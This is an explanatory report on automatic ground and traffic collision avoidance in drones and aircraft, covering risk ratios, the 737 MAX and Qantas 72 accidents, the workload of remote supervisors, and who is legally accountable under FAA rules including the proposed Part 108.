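This measure doesn't account for whether the aircraft would have crashed without the system. A needless climb that ended safely counts as protection, and a crash that the system caused counts as a failed rescue. Most activations in the study were probably necessary, since the test autopilot was deliberately flying at the ground, but many happened with a comfortable margin left. Rerunning each flight with the system off would show which activations were needed.

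Some failures involve no broken part. To find them, Hobbs and colleagues applied Systems Theoretic Process Analysis to their planned formation-flying test. For each command, the analyst asks whether it could be dangerous to give it in the wrong situation, withhold it, give it too early or too late, or stop it too soon or too late. In a terrain escape, for example, the automation could start the correct climb two seconds late or stop the correct turn halfway.

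Traffic systems can show false or misleading aircraft tracks, which ASSURE (2021), a group of universities that does research for the FAA, attributes to errors in both ground and airborne sensors. A false track can make an uncrewed aircraft dodge traffic that doesn't exist and possibly fly into the path of a real aircraft.

### Risk ratio and the proposed targets

A protective system is worthwhile if it prevents more accidents than it causes. The usual measure is the risk ratio, the risk of collision with the system divided by the risk without it:

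$$\text{risk ratio}=\frac{R_{\text{outside}}+R_{\text{unresolved}}+R_{\text{induced}}}{R_{\text{without}}}$$

*R*_outside covers collisions the system isn't meant to prevent, for example because it switches off when the landing gear is down. *R*_unresolved covers collisions it tries and fails to prevent, and *R*_induced covers those it causes. A ratio of 0.1 means the system cuts collisions by 90%, and a ratio above one means the aircraft would be safer without it. LeClair and colleagues invert the ratio in one sentence, but their formula gives it as used here.

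They also propose limits on how often Auto-GCAS may fail in small private aeroplanes, borrowed from FAA guidance on traffic collision avoidance:

| Failure | Proposed limit per flight hour | Ordinary limit for the smallest aeroplanes |
|---|---|---|
| Failing to clear terrain | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶, for a catastrophic failure |
| Activation that creates a collision risk, near an airport | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵, for a hazardous failure |
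| Activation that creates a collision risk, en route | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵, for a hazardous failure |

The en-route limit is no looser than usual for this class of aeroplane. But the limit near airports is a thousand times looser than the one for the largest aeroplanes under the same part of the regulations, which must keep hazardous failures below 10⁻⁷ per hour.

The limit for failing to clear terrain is looser because the system only has to outperform the average pilot in an emergency that already exists. That reasoning doesn't excuse an activation that endangers a safe aircraft, and LeClair and colleagues accept that such activations must be rarer. They justify the limits for induced risk by the lives the system would save overall and by the pilot's ability to disconnect it.

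The 10⁻³ limit makes sense only as the hourly rate at which the system becomes unable to do its job. An accident also requires the aircraft to hit the ground before anybody notices the fault. If aircraft hit the ground once in 1,000 hours, their accident rate would be about 100 times the fatal accident rate of US general aviation, which was 0.98 per 100,000 hours in the FAA's baseline year of 2019.

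### The Boeing 737 MAX

LeClair and colleagues conclude from the Boeing 737 MAX that it is not enough to show that a system prevents accidents, because it may also cause them. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was software that moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was too high. Boeing added it to make the aircraft handle more like earlier 737s. MCAS relied on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two.

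On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. According to the final report by Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (2019), a repair shop had probably miscalibrated it. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS began pushing the nose down for up to about nine seconds at a time. It stopped when a pilot used the trim switch on the control column, and started again five seconds after the pilot released the switch. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times. The aircraft crashed about 12 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

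On 10 March 2019, the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 jumped to about 75 degrees while the right one showed about 15. The crew cut electric power to the stabiliser, but at high speed they couldn't turn the manual wheel to bring the nose back up. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Ethiopia's final report (2022) puts the crash about six minutes after take-off, less than four minutes after the first MCAS command. All 157 people on board died, bringing the death toll from the two accidents to 346.

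Both crews had minutes to respond, far longer than pilots had in most of the emergencies in earlier sections. In its safety assessment, Boeing had expected pilots to need only seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in September 2019 that Boeing had classified an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", a fairly mild category, because it assumed that pilots would recognise and correct it. Boeing had tested this in a simulator by moving the stabiliser, but without the other warnings that a false angle-of-attack reading sets off. The two crews also faced a shaking control column and conflicting airspeed and altitude readings.

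A US House committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended activation in a simulator, rather than the four seconds the guidance assumed, and had judged the result catastrophic.

The FAA cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020, after 20 months on the ground. MCAS now compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree too much. It acts only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and its action is weak enough for pilots to overcome with the control column alone. Pilots must also train for the failure in a simulator.

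### Qantas Flight 72

Comparing sensors works only as well as the software that compares them. On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330 with 315 people on board, was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when one of the three units that supply air data to its flight computers began to send brief spikes of false data. Some spikes put the angle of attack at more than 50 degrees when it was about 2.

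According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's 2011 final report, when a spike made one reading differ too much from the others, the flight computers ignored it and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. If a second spike arrived just as that period ended, the computers could accept it as real. They did so here, and pushed the nose down to prevent a stall that wasn't happening.

The captain pulled back on the sidestick at once, but the aircraft didn't respond immediately. It lost nearly 700 feet before returning to its altitude, and less than three minutes later it pitched down again. At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously, many because they weren't wearing seat belts. The crew had plenty of height to save the aircraft but no time to prevent the injuries. They landed at Learmonth about 50 minutes after the first dive.

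Airbus first gave crews a procedure for isolating a faulty unit, and later rewrote the software for the whole fleet. Investigators never found what had triggered the spikes. They knew of no other case of this weakness causing a dive in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the similar A340. A system that just met the en-route limit proposed for Auto-GCAS would cause about 280 dangerous activations over the same number of hours. The A330 was therefore far more reliable than that limit requires, but the one known case still injured more than a third of the people on board.

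### Losing the pilot who corrects the mistake

LeClair and colleagues classify an erroneous activation of Auto-GCAS as "major", the same category Boeing had used for MCAS. They acknowledge that it can become hazardous or catastrophic if the pilot doesn't respond properly, so they require a distinct alert, a procedure in the flight manual and a way to disconnect the system immediately. They expect pilots to correct most erroneous activations by day in clear weather, even fairly close to the ground. In cloud, a pilot first has to check other instruments to tell whether the activation is wrong.

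A remote supervisor is always in roughly the position of a pilot flying in cloud, with a link delay added. The automation has authority because the supervisor would be too slow, so the safety case can't rely on the supervisor to correct it within seconds.

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose that without the system an aircraft has one collision in a million flight hours, and that the system prevents 98% of these. Suppose also that it makes one dangerous erroneous activation in 100,000 hours, which is the proposed en-route limit, and that each is fatal unless somebody corrects it. If *q* is the share that somebody corrects, then

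$$\text{risk ratio}=\frac{0.02\times10^{-6}+(1-q)\times10^{-5}}{10^{-6}}$$

If a pilot corrects 99% of the system's mistakes, the risk ratio is 0.12, meaning the system prevents nearly nine in ten collisions. With the same equipment and failure rate, but nobody able to correct any mistakes, the ratio is about 10, a roughly tenfold increase in risk.

To break even, somebody has to correct just over 90% of the mistakes. How likely that is depends on how long a wrong manoeuvre takes to become fatal. With the response times assumed earlier (a median of six seconds, plus two for the link), the results are:

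| Time before the mistake becomes fatal | Share corrected | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 8 s | 50% | 5.0 |
| 10 s | 72% | 2.8 |
| 15 s | 94% | 0.63 |

The break-even point is about 13.5 seconds. This estimate favours the supervisor, because recognising that the aircraft is making a mistake is harder than responding to an alert that is always right. But the table supports the argument only for mistakes that turn fatal within seconds, such as a wrong turn in a valley, because a supervisor can't correct those in time. A needless climb in empty sky may leave minutes to respond, so a supervisor can still be useful there.

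The result also depends on how dangerous the flight was to begin with. If the risk without the system were one collision in 10,000 hours instead of one in a million, the ratio would be 0.12 even if nobody corrected anything. LeClair and colleagues cite a similar historical rate for fatal accidents in small single-engine aeroplanes in poor visibility, although it covers many causes besides terrain. An uncrewed aircraft with a carefully planned route should do much better. A safer aircraft needs a more reliable emergency system, because there are fewer accidents for the system to prevent.

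Many of these collisions would kill no one because nobody is on board. That lowers the stakes, but it doesn't change the ratio unless the mistakes happen in different places from the accidents they replace. For example, the outcome is far worse if an aircraft that would have hit an empty hillside instead climbs into an airliner.

### What could replace the pilot's correction

To get the ratio back to 0.12 without a pilot, the designer has to reduce dangerous erroneous activations a hundredfold, from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁷ per hour.

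**Independent sensors** can do much of this. Suppose a second source of data blocks every dangerous activation except those in which both sources are wrong in the same way. If one fault in 100 affects both, the risk ratio is 0.12, as good as with the pilot. If one in ten does, the ratio is 1.02, and the system is no longer worth having. The second source therefore has to be different enough that the two rarely fail in the same way. LeClair and colleagues suggest a radio altimeter where the aircraft has one, though only as a check, because it can give spurious readings. A second sensor doesn't help if the fault is in the logic that compares the sensors, as it was on Flight 72.

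When the sources disagree, the system should usually stay off. Emergencies are rare, so one is unlikely to happen while it is off. If needless disagreements disabled the system for 1% of flying time, it would prevent about 97% of collisions instead of 98%.

**Limited authority** slows the effects of a mistake. In the design that LeClair and colleagues assume, the collision system can only send requests to a separate autopilot, which applies its normal limits. A single fault may cause a wrong turn at a normal rate, but it can't move a control surface to its full travel. The aircraft still completes the wrong turn unless someone intervenes.

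Limiting the climb rate gives a supervisor more time to correct a mistaken climb. An aircraft climbing at 1,000 feet per minute takes a minute to reach traffic 1,000 feet above, which is enough for a supervisor who needs 21 seconds. At 3,000 feet per minute it takes 20 seconds, which is too short. In open airspace, a limit on climb rate can therefore restore most of the supervisor's ability to correct the error, but next to a ridge it restores very little. The limit also has to cover repeated actions. Boeing originally let MCAS move the stabiliser by 0.6 degrees per activation and later raised this to 2.5, but the more serious problem was that the software could activate repeatedly.

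Running many simulations is a good way to find errors in logic. LeClair and colleagues note that some of these errors recur whenever the same conditions do, so a computer that tries enough combinations will eventually find them. Flight tests alone would miss too many. But the simulated flights must resemble the flights in which mistakes would happen. Even if all 64,493 flights in Hook and colleagues' study had lasted two minutes, they would add up to only about 2,150 hours, most of it spent flying towards the ground. At a rate of 10⁻⁵ dangerous activations per hour, we would expect 0.02 in that time.

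Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁷ per hour would take about 30 million hours without a failure. Hobbs and colleagues cite an estimate that testing an autonomous controller by traditional methods could take hundreds of billions of hours. Computers can simulate 30 million hours, but only with the faults that somebody thought to include. Engineers could easily have simulated two data spikes 1.2 seconds apart, but that fault was hard to anticipate. Simulation therefore lowers the failure rate, but its results can't show by how much.

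**Suppressing activations near runways** prevents mistakes where there is least room to recover. LeClair and colleagues argue that if a system suppresses activations during take-off and landing, the designer only has to show that failures are rare enough in other low flying, a small share of the total. In the illustrative example, if nine in ten dangerous activations would have happened near runways, suppressing those would cut the ratio from 10 to about 1. That is only enough for the system to do no net harm, and it gives up protection near airports.

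The suppression in NASA's software was less thorough. Hook and colleagues replayed 2,318 real flights from March 2021, about 930 hours of flying, and found that the system would have activated 3,482 times without suppression and 1,819 times with it. The share of flights with no activation rose from 40% to 66%. The activations were mostly nuisances, so the drop doesn't show how many dangerous ones the software would have prevented. Some aircraft flying circuits set the system off repeatedly at the same point, just outside the suppressed area.

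**Staged release** begins with the system switched on but unable to act. In a 2015 project that Hobbs and colleagues describe, the automatic air collision avoidance system only recorded when it would have taken over, while a safety pilot kept the aircraft apart. Hobbs and colleagues' planned test would run only by day, in good weather and away from other traffic. Trials like these find common faults before anyone depends on the system. For the trials to be useful for an uncrewed aircraft, testers should count every correction by the safety pilot as a possible accident, because nobody will be on board to make it later.

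Rare faults would still go undetected. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 1,000 hours a year, would take 300 years to collect 30 million hours. If dangerous activations occurred at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, the fleet would have about one a year, so a year without one would be weak evidence of a lower rate.

The methods work best together. If a second sensor stopped 90% of dangerous activations and a limit on the automation's authority let a supervisor correct 90% of the rest, the ratio would be 0.12 again. This calculation assumes that the two methods fail independently, but a fault that corrupts both the aircraft's data and the supervisor's display would defeat both.

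### Faults that a whole fleet shares

Aircraft with the same software have the same errors from the day it is installed, whereas mechanical parts usually wear out at different times. In Hook and colleagues' simulations, left-turning escapes succeeded 96.6% of the time and right-turning ones 98.8%. They think the likely cause was the tuning of the software that predicts the aircraft's path. In a 30-knot wind, the error in its left-turn prediction exceeded what they considered acceptable by up to 200 feet. Every aircraft with that tuning would be slightly worse at escaping to the left.

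Terrain maps are another shared weakness. LeClair and colleagues report that nearly all the serious defects first found in military ground collision systems came from inaccurate, corrupted or missing terrain data. If an operator sends a faulty map to its whole fleet overnight, every aircraft that flies through the same valley the next day may try to avoid the same nonexistent hill. Satellite-navigation jamming could also mislead all the aircraft in a region at once.

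An average failure rate doesn't show whether faults are independent or shared across aircraft. Suppose 1,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year, and the system causes one accident in ten million hours. If the faults are independent, that means an accident every three or four years. If they are shared, the same average could mean no accidents for a century and then 30 in a day. The risk ratio is the same in both cases, but a supervisor who could handle one wrong activation could not handle the same one on all four of their aircraft at once.

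Operators can limit the damage by installing updates on a few aircraft first and by keeping some of the fleet on the previous map or software version. They also need to be able to switch off a suspect function quickly. If the underlying risk is one in a million hours, turning off ground collision avoidance in the example fleet for a week would carry about a 6% chance of an accident that the system would have prevented. That is a small risk to accept if the fault might affect every aircraft.

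After the Lion Air accident, the FAA and Boeing relied on pilots to handle the failure while Boeing worked on new software. In November 2018 the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions for dealing with the failure to the flight manual. The following month, the FAA estimated that without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime. The aircraft kept flying, and the second accident came less than five months after the first.

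## The work left to human supervisors

Once automation handles the emergencies that last seconds, most of the work left to people is slow, and much of it happens before take-off or after landing. After the Lion Air accident, for example, people had weeks to decide whether the 737 MAX should keep flying, a decision no onboard computer could have made.

### Before the flight

People still decide what the automation will treat as an emergency. Zipline, a drone delivery company, said in written answers published on DroneXL's *Zipline* (2026) page that each of its drones makes over 500 safety checks per second and chooses its own response to a problem. A 20-minute flight includes about 600,000 checks. If each check had a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm and the checks were independent, 45% of flights would have at least one false alarm. Successive checks of the same sensor aren't independent,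 so the true share would be lower. Still, an engineer who sets the alarm limit for one of these checks affects far more flights than anyone watching a display.

The FAA has authorised Zipline to make up to 400 flights a day from each of 75 sites around Dallas-Fort Worth, or 30,000 a day in total. At that volume, if parachutes opened needlessly once in every 100,000 flights, it would happen about every three days.

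People also approve the routes and the places to land. The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) for Wing, Alphabet's drone delivery company, requires the remote pilot to survey the site beforehand. The pilot has to identify obstacles, check that the command link is strong enough along the whole route, confirm that the launch and recovery sites are suitable, and assess the risk. The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) for Zipline requires the same survey. It also requires that someone has verified within the previous seven days that the parachute has no known safety defects, and that any drone that has had maintenance first makes a test flight.

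The FAA gives drones little credit for finding their own landing sites. When the agency set the *Airworthiness Criteria* (2024) for Wing's Hummingbird drone, an industry group asked whether an unplanned landing in a safer place would count as a failure in reliability tests. The FAA agreed that such landings might improve safety, but said any landing outside the sites it had accepted in advance would count as a failure.

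For larger aircraft, someone has to plan what happens if the link fails. Bleakley and Sunil recommend choosing holding points for every phase of flight, well away from main traffic flows. They also want the plan to specify the aircraft's altitudes on the way to the holding point, so that controllers can predict its climb or descent as well as its course.

Supervisors must also approve the terrain data before it reaches the fleet and decide when a protection may be off, for example during an inspection close to a cliff. The last step, releasing the aircraft, is partly automatic. Under the Hummingbird criteria, either the design or an operating limit must prevent take-off when the link is too weak.

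### During the flight

In flight, the supervisor's main advantage is information that the aircraft lacks. Zipline's short-range drone can fly 24 miles one way, which takes about 21 minutes at the company's stated cruising speed of 70 miles per hour. A 20-mile-per-hour headwind adds eight minutes. The onboard computer can work out whether the battery will last, so a supervisor adds little there. But the supervisor may know that a storm is approaching the destination, or that a controller wants the aircraft to wait.

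One of Bleakley and Sunil's simulations shows this kind of judgement. An uncrewed aircraft was surveying an area beside an airway when its traffic system warned of a conflict with an airliner. The system had projected a straight path for the aircraft, but the remote pilot knew that it was due to turn before the conflict would occur, so he did nothing. The alert ended about 20 seconds later when the aircraft turned. Software that accounted for the planned route could have reached the same conclusion, so this advantage may not last.

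Human judgement also helps only if the procedures leave room for it. In another simulation, the uncrewed aircraft was coming in to land when a helicopter overtook it from behind and above. The remote pilot followed the prescribed response and climbed away, which brought the two aircraft closer together. A turn to the left would have been easier and safer. A computer could have followed that rule just as well, so having a person in charge brought no benefit.

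Talking to controllers can also create work. In earlier simulations in the same series, the remote pilot tended to report traffic that the controller was already preparing to manage. Bleakley and Sunil therefore suggest that, after an early alert in controlled airspace, the pilot should wait briefly and listen before calling. That advice suits a pilot handling one aircraft better than a supervisor who may be listening to four frequencies.

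### After the flight

After an automatic action, someone has to find out whether it was necessary, a nuisance or the result of a fault. One event is rarely enough to decide whether to ground the fleet, as two parachute landings in Texas illustrate. On 26 July 2026, a Zipline drone came down on a residential street in Greenville, about three feet from a parked pickup. On 4 September, another landed in the southbound lanes of a highway in Cypress. Neither landing hurt anyone.

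Whether two landings in 40 days suggest a new fault depends on the usual rate. If the fleet averaged one landing every six months, the chance of two or more in a given 40-day period would be 2%, which should worry the reviewer. If it averaged one a month, the chance would be 38%. DroneXL asked Zipline for the rate and whether the two landings had the same cause, but the company's September answers didn't address either question. An internal reviewer would presumably have the rate and the flight data.

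The reviewer may then recommend a software change, which can alter every aircraft at once. In September 2026, Zipline co-founder Ryan Oksenhorn said that an update to the company's drones had shortened the median mission by 48 seconds and left more charge in the battery at landing, without hardware changes.

Zipline (2026) listed a change-management process as one of its key approvals in slides for a regional meeting of the International Civil Aviation Organization. It also asked regulators not to restart the approval process for every deployment. That would let the company fix faults sooner but make its own review of each change more important.

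### How five operations divide the work

Zipline has gradually moved work from people to the aircraft. The FAA's *Petition for Exemption; Summary of Petition Received; Zipline, Inc* (2023) records the company's request to replace visual observers, who watch the sky from the ground, with automatic detection of other aircraft. Zipline later received permission to deliver without observers in Salt Lake City and Bentonville, Arkansas, according to FreightWaves' *Zipline secures key operational approval for drone package deliveries*.

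Zipline's staff now monitor every flight, but nobody flies the drones by joystick or watches live video from them. If the onboard software determines that a drone must leave the airspace immediately, the drone stops its propellers, releases its parachute and sounds an alert. A local team then collects it. The company's slides list approval for one pilot to oversee 100 aircraft, but they don't name the regulator or give the number one person watches in practice. Zipline's US waiver allows only six, but it covers flights within the pilot's sight.

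Wing's limits on aircraft per pilot also vary. Its application for the Hummingbird proposed up to 20. Australian approvals allow up to 50, as Warwick reports in *Australia Leads Wing's Latest Drone Delivery Expansion*. The US waiver allows up to 100, but not for paid deliveries beyond the pilot's sight. It also requires enough observers to watch the airspace for two miles around each drone. If 100 drones were widely spread, the observers would have to cover about 1,260 square miles.

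Wisk, a Boeing subsidiary, is developing an electric air taxi that would carry four passengers and no pilot. Wisk and Boeing's *Concept of Operations for Uncrewed Urban Air Mobility* (2022) describes ground supervisors who would each oversee several aircraft, and Wisk has spoken of about three. Reliable Robotics' approach is closer to ordinary remote piloting. In November 2023 it flew a Cessna Caravan with nobody on board while a remote pilot supervised from a control centre about 50 miles away.

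The MQ-9 Reaper, a large military drone, needs more people per aircraft. Its basic crew is a pilot and a sensor operator, according to the US Air Force's fact sheet. The Air Force has also tried ground stations that let one pilot control up to four Predators, an earlier type of drone, but a combat mission can demand a whole crew's attention.

| Operation | What people can command | What the aircraft does alone | Aircraft per person |
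|---|---|---|---|
| Zipline deliveries, operating | Staff monitor flights; the company's answers do not list their commands | Flies the route, returns to a dock or releases its parachute | Up to 100 approved, according to Zipline |
| Wing deliveries, operating | Manual flight when necessary, under the US waiver | Flies the route; returns, descends or holds position in an emergency | Up to 50 in Australia; up to 100 under the restricted US waiver |
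| Wisk air taxi, planned | High-level commands, such as a diversion | Flies the whole route, including urgent manoeuvres | About three planned |
| Reliable Robotics cargo aircraft, in development | Changes to the flight, including those requested by controllers | Taxis, takes off, flies and lands | One in the 2023 flight |
| MQ-9, operating | Direct control of the aircraft, sensors and weapons | Flies a stored route if the link fails | One aircraft for a crew of two |

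The ratios are not directly comparable. The supervisor of a small drone that can end a flight under a parachute has fewer decisions to make than the supervisor of an air taxi with four passengers. The figures for Zipline and Wing are also legal maximums, which the companies may rarely reach.

### Taking over after an automatic action

When an automatic manoeuvre ends, the supervisor may find the aircraft off its route, at an unplanned altitude and short of fuel or battery charge. The supervisor's most urgent task is to judge whether it can still fly safely. A six-rotor drone that has lost a motor may look steady on the display but have little spare power to cope with another failure. It should probably land soon, even if it could complete its delivery.

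The supervisor also has to work out why the aircraft acted. If it climbed to avoid a real aeroplane, the traffic system should stay on. If it climbed because of a false radar track, it may do so again, and the supervisor may need to inhibit the function. The aircraft's movement looks the same in both cases, so the display should show which sensor detected the danger and whether another sensor also detected it.

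Controllers need to know where the aircraft will go next. Sakakeeny and colleagues describe a timeline in which a lost-link event continues after the connection returns. It ends only when the remote pilot and the controller have agreed how to return the aircraft to its flight plan or put it on a new route, and normal operations have resumed. Until then, the controller may still have to move other aircraft out of its way.

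Even this relatively calm stage can be confusing. In Bleakley and Sunil's lost-link simulation, the remote pilot spoke to the controller by telephone until the link returned. The controller then couldn't tell exactly when normal radio contact had resumed, and the pilot didn't know when to hang up. Both problems, though not dangerous, distracted a pilot who had only one aircraft. A supervisor with several aircraft would also have to remember what each of the others was doing before the call.

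After a parachute landing, people still have work to do on the ground. When the drone landed on the highway in Cypress, somebody had to protect traffic from it and remove it. In its answers, Zipline says that it dispatches a local team immediately and that emergency services receive training beforehand, but it gives no typical arrival time and doesn't explain who would close a traffic lane.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

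The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the wider problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about people who run industrial plants. Designers often automate a task because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people the tasks they can't work out how to automate, which may be the hardest ones. The operator then has to watch the automation and take over when it fails.

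Bainbridge argued that automation makes both monitoring and taking over harder. People struggle to watch a display closely for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. Their skills also fade without practice, although taking over from a failed system requires more skill than normal operation. Someone who has only been watching a process may also have to reconstruct its recent history, which a person controlling it would already know. She noted that plant operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the process was doing.

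Automation can also hide a slow failure by compensating for it. If one motor on a drone weakens, the flight controller can speed up the others to hold altitude until they have no spare power left. A supervisor who watches only altitude and speed would see nothing wrong until the drone began to fall.

Bainbridge considered a reliable automatic response necessary when a failure happens too fast for people to respond, and thought that a plant without one should not be built if the consequences of failure were unacceptable. Her argument is therefore compatible with automatic collision avoidance, but it applies more strongly to the slower problems left to supervisors.

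Some evidence from uncrewed aircraft supports her. In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (2013), Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues asked 30 people to supervise several simulated vehicles for four hours with little to do. They were distracted for almost half the time. The best performer was also the most attentive, but some who did nearly as well were distracted for about 30% of the session. NASA's trial of automatic traffic avoidance, described earlier, showed a more direct effect on performance. When the automation silently failed, the pilots took more than twice as long to send the manoeuvre as when they had flown manually throughout.

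An accident near Nogales, Arizona, in April 2006 shows how a person can fail even with minutes to respond. US Customs and Border Protection was using a Predator B drone to watch the border. According to the National Transportation Safety Board, the pilot's console locked up, so he moved control to the one beside it without first matching the lever positions. One lever on the second console was set to cut off the engine's fuel.

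The pilot saw that the aircraft was losing height but didn't know why. He shut down the ground transmitter so that the aircraft would begin its lost-link procedure and climb by itself. It couldn't climb because it had no engine power, and it crashed without injuring anyone. The pilot had flown this type for only 27 hours. This supports Bainbridge's point about unfamiliar takeovers, but a checklist would also have prevented the accident, and better consoles would have made his mistake less likely.

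The argument about fading manual skill is weaker for delivery drones. Zipline's supervisors don't fly by joystick, so they have no manual flying skill to lose in that job. But they need to diagnose faults and choose between imperfect options, and those skills can fade too. Zipline reports more than 2.5 million deliveries since 2016 without a serious injury. That is good evidence about its operation as a whole, but it doesn't show how often a supervisor's decision affected the outcome.

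Supervisors can train for rare events in simulators, as Bainbridge recommended. A supervisor can practice twenty link failures in a week in a simulator but might see only one a year in real flying. Instructors can't simulate a fault that nobody has imagined, so they also need to teach supervisors how to investigate unfamiliar ones. Bainbridge also noted the irony that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training, because people so rarely have to intervene.

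A specialist team would get more practice on real events. Zipline makes about 3,000 deliveries a day worldwide, according to its slides. If one in 10,000 needed an unusual human decision, there would be about 110 such events a year. Shared among 100 supervisors, that is about one each, while each member of a team of five would handle about 22. The specialists would have to learn what had happened, but there is time for a two-minute briefing when the aircraft can fly for another twenty. The arrangement fails if many aircraft need the team at once.

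### Why one person seems able to supervise many aircraft

A common estimate of how many vehicles one person can supervise is called fan-out. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, computer scientists who study robots, proposed it in 2003. If each vehicle can operate alone for a time *NT* and then needs attention for a time *IT*, one person can handle

$$N=\frac{NT+IT}{IT}$$

vehicles. Suppose each aircraft needs one minute of attention every half hour. The formula gives 30 aircraft, but the supervisor would then be busy all the time and requests would pile up. If requests arrive at random, a standard queueing formula gives these approximate waits:

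| Aircraft | Share of time the supervisor is busy | Average wait for attention |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 50% | 30 seconds |
| 21 | 70% | 70 seconds |
| 27 | 90% | 4.5 minutes |

A 70-second wait is usually acceptable for a change of route, but it would be fatal if another aircraft were 22 seconds away. If the supervisor also had to handle emergencies that last seconds, even two aircraft could be too many. One would occupy the supervisor for one minute in 30, so more than 3% of the other's emergencies would begin while the supervisor was busy. The supervisor could not meet a requirement to respond in time to 99% of them, even by responding instantly when free.

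Giving the automation authority over time-critical events removes that limit. In this example, one person can then supervise about 20 aircraft instead of one, although each aircraft needs about as much attention as before. The supervisor is much busier but no longer has to be available at every moment.

Some experiments support fairly high ratios of vehicles to supervisors. Cummings and Guerlain (2007) found in *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* that people could manage up to 12 simulated missiles at a time but did markedly worse with 16. Occasionally redirecting missiles is simpler than supervising aircraft that have to land and coordinate with air traffic control, so the result does not establish a ratio for air taxis.

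The calculation for 21 aircraft also leaves out the work that follows automatic actions. Suppose each aircraft has one such action every 20 flight hours, and each takes ten minutes to sort out. That adds half a minute of work per flight hour, so the same workload would cover only 16 aircraft. It also makes the work uneven. During those ten minutes, the other 15 aircraft would make about five requests, which would all have to wait.

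The average also hides differences between flights. In one of Bleakley and Sunil's simulations, a remote pilot had a very high workload with just one aircraft, which he was using to survey an area while two other aircraft flew through it unpredictably. If one of a supervisor's 16 aircraft needed that much attention, the other 15 would effectively be unsupervised.

A person supervising 100 aircraft who looked at each one for five seconds would need more than eight minutes to see them all, so they would learn of most problems only from an alarm. Sakakeeny and colleagues distinguish supervisory control, in which the human decides when to intervene, from automated control, in which the machine decides when to involve the human. A ratio of one person to 100 aircraft may be called supervisory control but work much more like automated control.

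A published ratio may also leave out other workers. The ratio in Wing's waiver, 100 aircraft per pilot, excludes the observers watching the sky. Zipline has meteorologists and local recovery teams. These people may still cost far less than 100 pilots, but total staff hours per flight hour would better measure how much human work remains.

The most serious omission is that aircraft often need help at the same time. A storm or a link failure could affect all 100 aircraft at once. If each needed a one-minute decision, the last would wait 99 minutes, while Zipline's short-range drone flies its full 24-mile range in about 21 minutes. The supervisor of such drones would have to send one command to the whole group, such as an order to land, even though it might be wrong for some of them.

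An operator could reduce this risk by spreading each supervisor's aircraft across different regions, so that one storm affects only a few of them. But the supervisor would then have to follow the weather, airspace and controllers in several places. Zipline's US waiver rules out this arrangement for the flights it covers. A pilot may supervise up to six drones, but only in one operating area at a time.

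## Responsibility and whether the remaining oversight is meaningful

Under US federal aviation regulations (14 CFR 91.3), the pilot in command is directly responsible for the operation of the aircraft and has final authority over it. In an emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may deviate from the flight rules as far as the emergency requires, but must explain the deviation in writing if the FAA asks.

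The international equivalent is in Annex 2 to the Chicago Convention, the International Civil Aviation Organization's rules of the air. It makes the pilot in command responsible whether or not they are handling the controls. The pilot also remains responsible for taking whatever action will best avert a collision, including following a resolution advisory (RA). US law extends the principle to small drones. The current eCFR text of *§ 107.19 Remote pilot in command* gives the remote pilot the same direct responsibility and final authority.

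### Authority without the power to act

These rules assume that the person in charge can intervene. According to a National Academies publication, when the FAA wrote its small-drone rules in 2016, it reasoned that even a fully preprogrammed flight needed a command link so that the remote pilot could intervene. If the link fails, or an automatic climb ends before the remote pilot notices it, the pilot still has legal authority but no practical control.

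The emergency exception also fits automatic action badly. Section 91.3 gives it to the pilot in command, who judges on the spot how far to depart from the rules. When Garmin Autoland lands against the flow of traffic, it acts on a judgement that engineers made years earlier, knowing nothing about that particular flight, and the exception does not cover those engineers.

Someone still has to be accountable for the result. Anna Dietrich, a consultant on aviation autonomy, told The Air Current that accountability differs from responsibility for a task because only a person, or an organisation made up of people, can be accountable. Reliable Robotics plans to give that role to a highly trained remote pilot. Brandon Suarez, who runs the company's work on integrating uncrewed aircraft, said that aviation is already set up this way and the company doesn't want to change it. He added that the company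 is still asking what information or capability a person needs before they can be held accountable for the aircraft.

### Part 108 and the end of the drone pilot

The FAA took a different approach in August 2025, when it proposed Part 108, its rules for routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight. The proposal has no pilot in command. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, an operations supervisor would be responsible for overall safety and security, while flight coordinators would oversee the aircraft directly and intervene if necessary. Neither would need a pilot certificate.

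The proposal gives "final authority" to the operations supervisor and only "tactical oversight" to the flight coordinator, as the drone school Pilot Institute explains. Legal authority would therefore move from the person following a flight to the person running the operation, who would not be watching the aircraft despite the title of supervisor. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) calls this a corporate responsibility model because the main responsibility for safety falls on the company.

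Flight coordinators would also lose most of their direct control. They would give high-level commands through a simplified interface, and the aircraft would compute how to carry them out. The FAA, in a passage that DroneXL quotes, says that the industry already relies more on technology than on human intervention, partly because a drone carries nobody who could take control. A company with a package-delivery permit could have up to 100 aircraft. The manufacturer would specify how many aircraft one coordinator may oversee, and the FAA would assess multi-drone operations case by case.

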